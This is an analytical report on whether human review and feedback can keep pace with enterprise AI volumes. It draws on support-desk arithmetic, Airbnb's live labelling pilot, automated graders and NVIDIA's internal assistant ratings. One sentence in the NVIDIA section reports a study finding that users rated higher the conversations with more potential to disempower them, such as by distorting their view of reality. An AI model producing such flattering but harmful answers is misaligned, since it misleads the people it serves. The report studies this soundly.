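# Whether continuous human feedback scales to the volume of interactions handled by enterprise AI systems

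## What human feedback is for and how much time it takes

Continuous human feedback means having people judge an AI system's outputs for as long as the system is in use, and using those judgments to adjust the system or how a company manages it. It is common in enterprise AI, the systems companies run for their customers and staff, such as chatbots that answer support tickets, assistants that answer employees' questions, and tools that sort insurance claims. Many of these systems now produce thousands of outputs a day, and a person still needs minutes to read one properly. Whether feedback can keep up depends a good deal on what the company wants it for.

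Companies rely heavily on people to evaluate their AI systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed AI agents (software that carries out tasks in several steps on its own) and found that 74 percent depended primarily on human evaluation, supplemented by automated methods. About a quarter of the systems served tens of thousands of users a day or more. The 74 percent figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks and the answers date from 2025. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of product teams, found a similar reliance on people. The teams wanted automated evaluation that scales, but in practice they relied on their own intuition, users' comments and experts.

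The use of human judgment to train language models grew out of work on robotics and games. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which behavior looked better. A second model learned to predict those choices, and the system then trained on the predictions, so people had to judge less than one percent of what it did. OpenAI applied the method to language in InstructGPT (2022), for which about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. Evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. The developer decides how many outputs people judge during training and when, but once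 a company deploys a model, the number of outputs depends on how much its customers use it.

### Three uses of feedback

Suppose a company's support desk receives 5,000 tickets a day, and an AI agent answers every one first and passes the ones it cannot resolve to a support worker. This volume is realistic for one large firm. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, says it receives around two million support requests a year, or roughly 5,500 a day.

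Feedback at a support desk can be explicit or implicit. People give explicit feedback on purpose, as when a customer clicks a thumbs-down or a support worker labels an answer as quoting the wrong refund period. The company infers implicit feedback from behavior, as when a customer repeats a question or a support worker rewrites half of a drafted reply before sending it. Implicit feedback takes no reviewer's time and grows in proportion to the number of interactions, but it is ambiguous, because a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

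The company can do three things with human judgments, and the work in each grows differently.

Correction means fixing a single output. If a support desk promises to catch every wrong answer, someone has to check every answer, so twice as many tickets take twice as many hours. Companies reduce this work through triage, which means ranking or filtering outputs to decide which ones to review first. A desk that sends only the riskiest tenth of its tickets to people cuts the work by 90 percent, but the remaining work still doubles when the tickets double, and any errors in the other nine tenths reach customers.

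Measurement means estimating how often the outputs are wrong. The sample needed for one overall rate hardly depends on volume. If the error rate is near 4 percent, reviewers can estimate it to within roughly two percentage points by checking about 400 randomly chosen tickets, whether the desk handled 5,000 tickets in the period or 500,000. At six minutes a ticket, that takes 40 hours. A company that wants a separate rate for each language, product or type of request needs a separate sample for each, so twenty categories at the same precision would take 8,000 tickets.

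Random sampling is less suited to finding rare failures. Intercom's *Announcing Monitors*, which introduces a tool for reviewing support conversations, calls it "a blunt tool" because a small sample will not reliably contain the riskiest cases. Intercom was selling the alternative, but the point is sound. If one of a day's 5,000 tickets involves a serious mistake with a customer in financial trouble, a random audit of 400 has an 8 percent chance of including it. Intercom's tool lets a company combine a steady random sample with a targeted search for signs of trouble, such as the AI agent repeating an answer without resolving the issue.

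Teaching means improving the system for later cases, and the time it takes depends more on the variety of tickets than on their number. Feedback on the three-thousandth password reset adds almost nothing to feedback on the first fifty. Suppose the desk gets 200 kinds of request, and reviewers need to judge 20 examples of each before they can write good guidance for the AI agent. They would have to review 4,000 tickets, a one-time job of 400 hours. The guidance would then become less useful because of drift, which is change over time in customers' questions, company policies or the model itself. If the guidance for a tenth of the request types went out of date each month, updating it would take about 40 hours a month. Both figures would change if the company added a new product or country, but not if more customers asked the same questions.

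Teaching often involves no retraining. Pan and colleagues found that 70 percent of deployed AI agents ran on off-the-shelf models that their builders steered with written instructions, without changing the models' weights. In Intercom's tool, a reviewer who marks a conversation as failed adds a note on what went wrong and can propose a change to the help documentation. One such edit changes the answer to every later ticket on the subject, so it is a far better use of six minutes than correcting one reply.

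### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts that face a flood of machine-written submissions, puts the limit on human review into one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each output takes at the required depth, and C is the total reviewer time available in that period for review at that depth. If the desk wants people to check every output, V is 5,000 a day. At six minutes per output, the review takes 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours, a day. If each reviewer manages six productive hours a day, the desk needs about 83 reviewers.

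With ten reviewers, C is 60 hours a day, enough for 600 tickets. Coverage, the share of all outputs that a person examines, is then 12 percent. If 4 percent of the answers are wrong, there are 200 wrong answers a day. Even if the reviewers spot every error in a random selection of tickets, they will catch about 24 and miss about 176, so a manager who counts only reported errors will underestimate the total.

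The desk could also fail by insisting that its ten reviewers look at all 5,000 tickets, which would leave 43 seconds for each. If it kept the six minutes per ticket and let unread tickets wait, the backlog would grow by 4,400 a day for as long as the volume held. Naito cites evidence from patent examination on the effect of shorter reviews: when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

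Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is sound enough, but the paper does not give a measured value of C for any real organization or a curve showing how fast review quality falls once the load exceeds C. A company would have to estimate both from its own records and update them as the load grows.

V is the number of outputs that need review, which depends on what the feedback is for. The same desk that needs 83 people for correction can audit 50 random tickets a day with one person working five hours. Webex's *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* reports that manual review often covers less than one percent of interactions in the contact centers that use its products, and presents this as a serious failing. (Webex belongs to Cisco, which sells automated review.) Reviewing one percent is nearly useless for correction, but it can be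 plenty for measuring an overall error rate if the tickets are chosen at random. Webex makes a better objection when it says the selection is often not random, because the interactions reviewed tend to be the accessible and manageable ones.

L varies even more than V. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide how to read the word "they" in short examples, and 100 examples took them one to two hours, or 36 to 72 seconds each. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work such as reports and spreadsheets made by AI models and by human experts, without telling them which was which. The underlying tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and grading one comparison took over an hour. Reviewing the desk's 5,000 outputs would occupy about eight reviewers at 36 seconds per output and more than 800 at an hour per output. A company that moves its AI system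 from answering questions to producing finished work may therefore fail to meet the condition even if volume doesn't rise.

An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's outputs, can reduce the reviewers' work. The grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. They do not regard the grader as a full substitute and still recommend human comparison. Automated graders are attractive because they cost less. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared ways of labelling the opinions in short texts, estimates that a model on the researchers' own hardware costs at most about a quarter of a cent per example, while three crowdworkers' labels for one example cost £0.41.

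### Volumes at deployed systems

Actual volumes range from about that of the desk in the constructed example to far more. Salesforce reports that the AI agent on its own help site has handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70 percent of them. In 2025 the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, gave a figure of 1.5 million over nine months, according to HR Dive, or again about 5,500 a day.

Fin, the support company formerly named Intercom, has been part of Salesforce since September 2026. It resolves more than two million conversations a week for its business customers, up from a little over one million in 2024. Reading two million conversations at six minutes each would take 200,000 hours a week. That would require about 6,700 reviewers with 30 productive hours each, while Fin employs about 1,400 people in total.

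That total is spread across many companies, however. When Intercom announced its review tool, it reported close to two million resolved queries a week across almost 8,000 customers, an average of about 250 a week, or 36 a day, for each. One person could read those in under four hours. Intercom surely has a few very large customers and many small ones, and for the small ones full human review is feasible today.

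The chief executive of Klarna, a payments company, said in November 2025 that its AI agent did the work of 853 full-time support workers, up from 700 at the start of that year, according to Customer Experience Dive. If a person can check an answer in a quarter of the time it would take to write it, checking every answer would occupy more than 200 full-time workers, or about a quarter of the labor saved.

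None of these figures is an error rate. A ticket counts as resolved when the AI agent closes it without a support worker, even if the customer leaves satisfied with a wrong answer. Resolution is implicit feedback, and a company that wants to know how often its answers are right still has to pay someone to read a sample of them.

Executives at larger operations no longer expect people to check everything. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, quotes Zach Maybury, the technology chief of the betting platform DraftKings, as telling a conference, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." Diya Jolly, the product and technology chief of the accounting software firm Xero, said at the same conference that companies can give an AI agent a lot of autonomy on tasks with a clear answer, because they can test its results against the expected outcome. She said it is hard to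 remove the person from tasks that involve judgment.

### Why expert time is scarcer

Jolly's line also separates cheap reviewers from expensive ones. Almost anyone can confirm that a reply quotes the right opening hours, but deciding whether to refund a customer whose contract predates the current terms takes someone who knows the terms, the exceptions and what the company did last time.

Experts who train AI are paid more than AI trainers in general. Mercor, an American firm that supplies experts to AI developers, pays an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general, according to Mercor figures cited in Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Some specialists earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives that rate for civil rights attorneys, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to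 $500 an hour for oncologists. At Mercor's two averages, pay alone for the desk's 500 daily hours would be $15,500 or $55,500 a day.

Cheap labels can also cost more than their listed price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowdworkers' labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only the reliable workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Students recruited locally were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

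Spending more money does not solve the shortage of experts who can give feedback. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand from AI developers is three to four times what the firm can supply. He has a commercial reason to say so, but *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* also says that expert labelling is hard to scale partly because few experts are available. The shortage is harder for a support desk to solve than for an AI developer, because no marketplace offers people who already know the desk's own refund exceptions. Its senior support workers can judge hard tickets, but they are also needed to answer customers.

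Suppose the desk's AI agent resolves 70 percent of tickets, as Salesforce's does. That leaves up to 1,500 a day for people, and a disproportionate share of those are difficult. If a difficult ticket takes a senior support worker 20 minutes, then an hour spent checking ten answers keeps three customers waiting. If twelve senior staff each review for an hour a day, they can check 120 answers, or 2.4 percent of the total, while 36 difficult tickets wait for someone else to pick them up. After four days, they would have enough judgments for a decent estimate of the error rate. Checking every answer would take 500 hours a day, but the twelve work a combined 72 hours a day.

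Automation can reduce the number of support staff available to review AI conversations while increasing the number of conversations to review. Salesforce cut its support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000 as its AI agents took over conversations, according to Benioff in HR Dive. The remaining staff have fewer routine tickets to answer, which may free some hours for review. But new support workers also learn the product by answering routine tickets, and a team that hires few beginners will eventually have few experienced staff to give feedback.

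## Support staff labelling cases as they work at Airbnb

A company can get feedback from its senior support workers without taking them off customer cases if they judge the AI system's drafts while they answer customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Airbnb, the lodging marketplace, and a pilot with 40 support workers. (The "agent" in the title is a person.) The evidence is mostly about teaching the AI system, because Airbnb used the judgments to retrain the models behind the drafts. Correction required no extra work in this setup, since support workers already had to read the drafts and decide what to send.

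### From a customer's message to a retrained model

When a customer writes in, Airbnb's software searches about ten thousand documents, including help articles, internal policies and past cases, in two stages. The first stage, retrieval, is quick but rough. One model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and selects the passages closest to the question. In the second stage, ranking, another model processes the question together with each selected passage and estimates the chance that the passage is relevant. A language model then writes a reply from the top eight passages. Airbnb's team found that supplying more than eight made the replies less helpful because it diluted the useful material.

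The support worker sees two suggested replies in random order, sometimes from different models, and labels the case in four steps:

1. Preference: which reply is better, and by how much.
2. Adoption: whether to use the suggested reply, with reasons in free text.
3. Relevance: whether the documents behind the reply bear on the customer's problem.
4. Missing knowledge: which policies, facts or unwritten practices the support worker relied on that the software had not supplied.

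Labels for missing knowledge depend most on the support worker having handled the case. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a guest complains about a charge for a reservation the host has not yet accepted. The labelling screen lets the worker pick out the reservation's "pending" status, the internal rule that a host has 24 hours to respond, and a similar past case.

An automated grader then checks the labels for contradictions with the reply the support worker sent, and human experts do the same for a sample. For example, a support worker might reject a draft over its formatting and then send a reply formatted the same way, or mark the cancellation policy as irrelevant and then advise the customer to cancel.

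Software discards weak or inconsistent labels, and Airbnb retrains all three models on the rest. The writing model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, while the retrieval and ranking models learn from support workers' judgments of whether passages are relevant. After testing the retrained models, Airbnb puts them into service, and support workers label the new drafts.

Airbnb keeps old labels in the training data when it adds new ones. This raised the precision of the document search by 8 percent on older cases and 4 percent on recent ones, compared with training on new labels alone. A label can therefore be useful for more than one round of training, which matters because each label takes a support worker's time.

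### Results of the pilot

The 40 support workers answered messages from US customers, with replies due within hours. Each worker labelled about 11 cases a day, or about 440 a day across the group. Together they labelled more than 5,000 cases, which is less than twelve working days of labelling at that rate.

Airbnb previously had people label logged and simulated conversations offline, in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool. Updating the models that way took three months, and the live system cut this to weeks. Airbnb had also built software to automate training and testing, so live labelling may not account for the whole reduction. Retraining does not seem to have become much faster since. Saberidokht still puts it at weeks in *From weeks to a day*, an Airbnb engineering post about speeding up evaluation.

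Zhao and colleagues compared the existing system with versions trained on offline labels and on live labels:

| Measure | Existing system | Offline labels | Live labels | Share of total gain added by live labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 51% |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 30% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 40% |
| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 59% |
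| Correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 45% |

Recall@75 is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the 75 retrieved, and precision@8 is the share of the eight top-ranked documents that are relevant. Automated graders score helpfulness. Citation overlap is the number of documents that both the model and a person cite, divided by the number that either cites. Support workers judge correctness, which covers facts and policy.

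The abstract gives a 14.8 percent improvement in precision over the existing system, but the improvement over training on offline labels was 4.1 percent. On average, 2.9 of the eight passages given to the writing model were relevant at the start, 3.2 after training on offline labels and 3.3 after training on live ones. Roughly half of the pilot's gains, and less than half for precision, therefore came from labelling live. Ordinary offline work could have produced the rest, though more slowly.

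Even that half may be an overestimate, because the test cases were the most recent tenth of the live-labelled ones. The same group of support workers, using the same screen, supplied both the training labels and the answers that the models had to match. Some of the advantage may also come from the labels being newer, although getting fresh labels is a large part of the reason to collect feedback continuously.

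Human evaluators preferred the retrained system's replies in 60 percent of comparisons and the old system's in 33 percent. Support workers' adoption rate rose by 4.5 percent. Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison for the system trained on offline labels.

Asking for several kinds of label proved worthwhile. When the team trained the writing model only on replies that support workers had strongly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation overlap fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team trained it only on preferred replies that workers had also chosen to use, citation overlap rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718. People can evidently like a reply that rests on the wrong documents, and asking whether they would use it catches some of those cases.

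How much the labels help also depends on the model. With live labels, the helpfulness score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.373 to 0.636. The score of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family rose only from 0.632 to 0.644, though its citation overlap improved from 0.105 to 0.122. A company that starts with a strong model should probably expect labels to help less with general writing and more with the use of company documents.

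### Removing unreliable labels

The automated filter removed 14.3 percent of the examples meant for the retrieval and ranking models and 34.5 percent of those meant for the writing model. Support workers therefore had to produce about 153 writing examples for every 100 that Airbnb used.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter by training on the same batches of live labels with and without it. With the filter, Recall@75 rose from 0.670 to 0.708 and citation overlap from 0.112 to 0.131. They considered the differences in precision, helpfulness and correctness statistically insignificant.

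The unfiltered live labels gave the same recall, precision and citation overlap, to three decimal places, as the offline labels, which had already gone through human review. The match could be a coincidence or a mistake in a table, and Zhao and colleagues do not comment on it. If the figures are correct, live labelling improved the document search only after the automated grader had removed the bad labels.

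The filter experiment also shows roughly how noisy these scores are. What appears to be the same system, trained on filtered live labels, scored 0.410 for precision and 0.713 for helpfulness in the main comparison, but 0.402 and 0.703 in the filter experiment. These differences are about half the size of the advantage that live labels had over offline labels. Live labels are probably better, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

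### Labelling during or after the conversation

Support workers have time to fill in a form between replies when messaging, but not during live chat. To test whether labelling could wait, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment on about 2,000 cases, which workers labelled either during the conversation or after it ended. They measured how often human reviewers and the automated grader found a label consistent with what the worker had told the customer, and averaged these verdicts into an agreement score.

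Agreement was almost the same whether support workers labelled during the conversation or afterwards for preference (about 67 percent), adoption (about 75 percent) and relevance (about 95 percent). For missing knowledge, it fell from 76.5 percent during the conversation to 63.9 percent afterwards. A likely reason is that the two drafts and their documents are still on the screen an hour later, but the worker may have forgotten which policy page resolved the case.

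The loss looks smaller if only the human reviewers are counted. Their agreement fell from 76.8 to 70.3 percent, while the grader's fell from 76.1 to 57.6 percent. Both drops were significant, but most of the 12-point difference comes from the grader, and it isn't clear why it agreed with late labels so much less often than the reviewers did.

Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting missing-knowledge labels immediately when the reply deadline allows, and collecting the other labels after the customer has an answer. Based on the median times they report, this would leave about 1.6 minutes of labelling during the conversation and move 4.1 minutes until afterwards. This makes live labelling more practical on a chat desk, but the total labelling time stays the same.

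Another option is to skip live labels and study failures later. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in Shenzhen whose builders replay logged conversations and have people, helped by AI, work out which stage went wrong. Retrieval nearly always included the right help entry among its first 50 results, but ranking put it first only 56 percent of the time. Changing the language model altered the final accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the builders worked on ranking.

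The Shenzhen team needed only 581 labelled queries, 492 of them for training. In a sealed test of 200 conversations, a better ranking model raised the number handled correctly from 173 to 177, and separately training the model that makes the final choice raised it to 181. These are small gains on a small test, but they required few labels. Airbnb's 40 support workers would label 581 cases in under two days. The method is less suited to finding knowledge that exists only in a support worker's head, which Airbnb's missing-knowledge labels collect.

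### How well the automated grader matches people

The pilot relied on an automated grader to check and filter labels, so the grader's accuracy matters. Zhao and colleagues say its verdicts correlate with human ones at above 0.90, and they use this to justify averaging the two. They calculated the correlation from eight pairs of averages, one for each of the four labels under immediate labelling and one for each under delayed labelling. Recalculating it from those pairs gives 0.90.

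This shows that the grader and the human reviewers agreed on which kinds of label were more reliable, but not that they agreed about individual cases. If each passes 75 percent of adoption labels and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on only 62.5 percent of the labels, even though their averages match. Matching averages may be enough for measurement, but to filter out individual labels, the company needs to know how often the grader and the reviewers agree case by case.

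Another Airbnb team made a case-by-case comparison for a different task. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had an expert audit AI-written summaries of 522 support cases. They compared the expert's verdicts with those of an automated grader and of ordinary human reviewers, who decided by majority over three passes. The grader matched the expert on whether a summary was true to the conversation 93.5 percent of the time, and the reviewers did so 92.9 percent of the time. The grader was also about 15 times faster.

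Those accuracy figures overstate how well both the grader and the human reviewers detected untruthful summaries. The other rates in the paper imply that only about one summary in twenty was untruthful, so a reviewer who approved everything would have been right about 95 percent of the time. The grader caught 73 percent of the untruthful summaries and the human reviewers caught 46 percent. But about six in ten of the summaries the grader flagged were truthful, as were two thirds of those the reviewers flagged. A grader like this is useful for triage, because a person can dismiss the false alarms. Letting it discard material on its own would be risky, and replacing it with the human reviewers would not have been safe either.

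Airbnb's standard for graders now seems stricter than the one in the pilot. *Eval-driven development*, a guide by Girme, Miller and colleagues at Airbnb that shares an author with the pilot, advises testing a grader on 50 to 100 expert-labelled examples, including bad ones, and aiming for agreement in the high 80s or 90s. The two graders behind the pilot's helpfulness scores each agreed with experts about 80 percent of the time.

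### The time labelling takes

Labelling a case was usually quick, with median times of 1.30 minutes for preference, 0.95 for adoption, 1.87 for relevance and 1.63 for missing knowledge, which add up to 5.75 minutes. The means add up to about 15.8 minutes because a minority of cases took far longer. Without the most extreme times, the means add up to roughly 10 minutes.

| Basis | Minutes per case | Hours per day for 11 cases |
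|---|---|---|
| Sum of medians | 5.75 | 1.1 |
| Sum of trimmed means | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Sum of means | 15.8 | 2.9 |

Zhao and colleagues prefer the median as the best indicator of effort. The median describes the typical case, but someone planning a rota needs the total, which depends on the mean. Some of the longest times, however, may come from support workers who left the form open while helping another customer, which would inflate the mean. The true total is probably between one and three hours a day.

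That is 13 to 36 percent of an eight-hour shift, yet Zhao and colleagues report that the labellers were about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling. They give no figures for this and do not say how they measured it. It could still be true, because support workers have to read the drafts and find the right policy anyway, so part of the recorded time is ordinary work. Staff who have hours to reply to a message may also have spare time for labelling. Chat staff have no such spare time at their busiest hour, so the pilot is poor evidence that labelling would not lower their productivity.

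At a support desk with 5,000 tickets a day, the pilot's 440 labelled cases would cover 8.8 percent of tickets. Labelling every ticket, at 11 per worker, would take about 455 support workers and between 480 and 1,300 hours a day. The lower figure is close to the 500 hours that six-minute reviews of every ticket would require, so labelling inside the conversation saves little time per judgment. But the time now comes from support workers, so each one who joins the scheme adds review capacity, and coverage can hold steady if staff numbers grow along with the tickets.

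Labelling 8.8 percent of tickets could provide many examples for teaching the system, but most of the labels would go to common requests. A desk that needed 20 examples of each of 200 kinds of request would have its 4,000 labels in nine days if requests were evenly spread, which they never are. A request that makes up one ticket in 2,000 arrives two or three times a day, and at the pilot's rate staff would label one every four or five days. Collecting 20 examples would take about 90 working days, and by then the policy might have changed.

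Zhao and colleagues propose several ways to use labelling time better, none of which the pilot tested. They would replace the full form with short optional labels that default to "skip", and ask for more labels on cases where the model is uncertain or judgments conflict. Support workers will skip optional labels more often when they are busy or the case is hard, so the remaining labels will give a skewed picture of the system. To correct for this, they propose giving more weight to labels from the kinds of case that people tend to skip.

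They also warn about fatigue. Eleven cases a day means 44 judgments on top of normal work, some with written reasons. People may do that carefully for a few weeks but get careless after six months, and the pilot was too short to find out. Zhao and colleagues suggest rotating the task and giving people breaks from it, which would help but would also reduce the number of labels.

The pilot covered only English, and each new language is likely to need its own labels, because Airbnb's work on summaries ran into different problems in different languages. The French summaries were less truthful, mainly because of numbers such as "quatre-vingt-quatre" (84, literally "four twenties and four"), while the Spanish ones more often left out the solution the support worker offered.

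The pilot also did not test groups larger than 40 people, a small part of Airbnb's support operation. Wu and colleagues estimate the savings from their note-taking system, which cut working time by 3 percent, at between 100,000 and a million hours a year. Even the lower figure implies more than three million hours of support work a year, or around 1,850 full-time people, of whom 40 would be about 2 percent. Airbnb does not appear to have published a larger trial.

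### Learning from support workers' edits

The note-taking system collects feedback without a form. During a conversation, a model writes short notes on the customer's problem and the promises made, and the support worker fixes any that are wrong or incomplete. Each edit corrects the model immediately, because the edited note goes back into its instructions and shapes the next notes on the same case. Airbnb also uses the edits to teach the model, saving the original and edited versions as pairs for later training.

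Edits are implicit feedback, and they need cleaning because some reflect one person's taste or a peculiarity of the case. Automated graders check the edited notes, people review a sample, and a stronger model rewrites the notes that fall short. Only pairs in which the new version is clearly better are used for training.

Training on edits improved the summaries slightly. Fine-tuning on an initial 30,000 examples had raised their overall quality from 0.787 to 0.879. A further 8,000 examples built from edits raised it to 0.885, with most of the improvement in completeness. The 3 percent saving in working time came from the whole note-taking system, compared with summaries written at the end of a conversation, so it is weak evidence of the value of the edits.

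Still, the edits took support workers almost no extra time, and their number grows with the caseload. They reveal less than the pilot's four labels, because an edit shows that a note was wrong and what should replace it, but not which document the software failed to find. A support desk could reasonably use edits on every case and the full form only on a small, varied selection.

### Cases that no support worker sees

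Live labels and edits both require a support worker on the case, which is becoming less common at Airbnb. About 40 percent of its support issues ended without a human in the third quarter of 2026, up from a third in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026). The share of issues that could yield such labels therefore fell from about 67 percent to 60 percent.

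The issues that still reach support staff are also likely to be the harder ones. Labels on them are useful for training the AI system, but they don't measure how well it handles the cases it closes alone. If the system wrongly tells a guest that a booking is non-refundable and the guest gives up, no support agent sees the case to label the error.

Girme and colleagues describe a different arrangement for systems in production. In their example, a fictionalized travel platform runs automated checks and graders on 5 percent of its live traffic each day, people review the outputs that these flag, and a product manager goes over the results weekly. At the 5,000-ticket desk, the graders would check 250 conversations a day. If they flagged a tenth, people would have 25 to read, which would take two and a half hours at six minutes each. The weakness is that people would not see any mistakes the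 graders missed in the other 225. Reading ten of those each day, chosen at random, would take one more hour.

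## Employees' ratings of NVIDIA's internal assistant

When no support worker sees a conversation, the person who asked the question can still rate the answer. The chipmaker NVIDIA collects such ratings on NVInfo AI, an assistant that answers employees' questions about benefits, company policies, IT problems and other internal matters. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used three months of ratings to retrain two parts of the assistant. The paper provides evidence about using ratings to teach the assistant, but it describes no step for correcting the answer an employee had complained about. The ratings are also a poor basis for measurement.

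NVInfo is open to more than 30,000 employees. About 800 use it in a given week, asking around 2,000 questions. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components, which cover finance, IT help and HR benefits, intranet documents in Microsoft's SharePoint, holidays, the cafeteria menu, people, and company policies. The assistant then rewrites the question as several search queries, retrieves and ranks documents, and writes an answer with links to its sources. Employees can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add an explanation.

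### How many answers get a rating

Employees gave 729 positive and 495 negative ratings in the three months. At 2,000 questions a week, they would have asked about 26,000 questions, so they rated 4.7 percent of the answers, and 1.9 percent of the answers got a negative rating. Shukla and colleagues describe participation as 495 employees out of 30,000, but one person can give several ratings, and many of the 30,000 may never have opened the assistant.

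Even the 1.9 percent is uncertain. Shukla and colleagues present the ratings as feedback from everyday use. In *Effective AI Agents Need Data Flywheels, Not The Next Biggest LLM*, NVIDIA speaker Arunagiri (2025) gave the same totals but said they came from a form the team had circulated, which asked employees to submit a few queries and report whether the answers were useful. If most of the ratings came through the form, the 26,000 ordinary questions are the wrong denominator, and employees may have made up some of the rated questions to fill in the form.

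Voluntary ratings are also scarce for other deployed assistants. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines a coding assistant used by Google's developers, and *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) examines a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers a public chatbot from Meta. By contrast, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial whose organisers asked participants for feedback after every completed analysis.

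| System | Share rated |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NVInfo | 4.7% of answers, if the ratings came from everyday use |
| Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Allen Institute's research assistant | under 2% of reports |
| Meta's chatbot | 4.8% of messages, 19% of conversations |
| Genomics assistant, feedback requested | 86.5% of conversations |

The feedback rate depends heavily on the unit used to calculate it. Meta's conversations averaged 23 messages, so each user had many chances to click. The genomics figure is the number of feedback forms divided by the number of conversations. One form could cover several conversations, so the true response rate may have been higher.

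Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate at Google to developers having little reason to interrupt their work. An employee who gets a bad answer usually gains more by asking again than by rating it. The genomics trial suggests that a company can get far more ratings by asking for them, at least from a small group that has agreed to take part.

### Who complains

Shukla and colleagues say that users report bad answers more readily than they confirm good ones. Yet 60 percent of NVInfo's ratings were positive, and positive ratings also slightly outnumbered negative ones on Meta's chatbot. The claim can still hold if most answers are good. If 10 percent of NVInfo's 26,000 answers were bad, for example, employees would have complained about 19 percent of the bad answers and praised only 3 percent of the good ones. If 40 percent were bad, they would have rated good and bad answers at about the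 same rate, just under 5 percent.

The ratings are consistent with either case, so NVIDIA cannot use them to estimate how often the assistant is wrong. Collecting ten times as many would not help if the same sorts of people gave them for the same reasons. A random audit of 400 answers would give a usable estimate of the error rate.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with a public chatbot and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79 percent of failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) breaks this down by users' skill with AI. The least skilled users gave no sign in 85.6 percent of failures, compared with 22.1 percent for the highly skilled. These are not workplace conversations, and the studies counted any sign of trouble, including a follow-up message. But if NVIDIA's staff behave similarly, complaints come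 disproportionately from skilled users, and the team will hear less about what confuses beginners.

The ratings people do give are often debatable. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that crowdworkers who reviewed ratings of an earlier Meta chatbot agreed with 70 percent of the likes and 79 percent of the dislikes. People can also like answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their view of reality. The problem at NVInfo would be more mundane, since an employee who receives a plausible but outdated leave policy has no reason to click thumbs-down.

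Implicit feedback can partly make up for missing ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each message a developer sent after receiving a reply. The model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings, and most of it was negative. Its labels matched human ones 75 percent of the time. This gives reviewers more possible failures to investigate, though a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer. NVInfo tracks repeated questions and abandoned sessions for the same purpose, but Shukla and colleagues report no results from these signals.

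### Finding the cause of a complaint

Some developers train models directly on users' ratings, but NVIDIA's team first tried to work out what had gone wrong, which a thumbs-down seldom reveals. For example, when an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the assistant replied that it didn't have enough information. The router had sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies, but the employee could reasonably have concluded that the document was missing.

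To trace such errors, reviewers need a record of each step. NVInfo logs which component received the question, how the assistant rewrote it and what the search returned. But company privacy rules limited how much of the full questions and answers the team could store, and the team had to remove personal information from what it kept.

The team looked for routing errors by giving the 495 rejected answers to an automated grader. The grader's instructions included more than a dozen worked examples, each with a question, the component that received it, a line of reasoning and a verdict. It flagged 140 cases, of which experts confirmed 32. The other 108, or 77 percent, were false alarms, though Shukla and colleagues give 77 percent as the rate at which the grader detected routing errors. The grader still helped with triage by cutting the experts' reading from 495 cases to 140. The team reports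 no human check of the other 355, so the grader may have missed some routing errors.

In their final count, Shukla and colleagues list 26 routing errors, or 5.25 percent of the complaints, without explaining the difference from 32.

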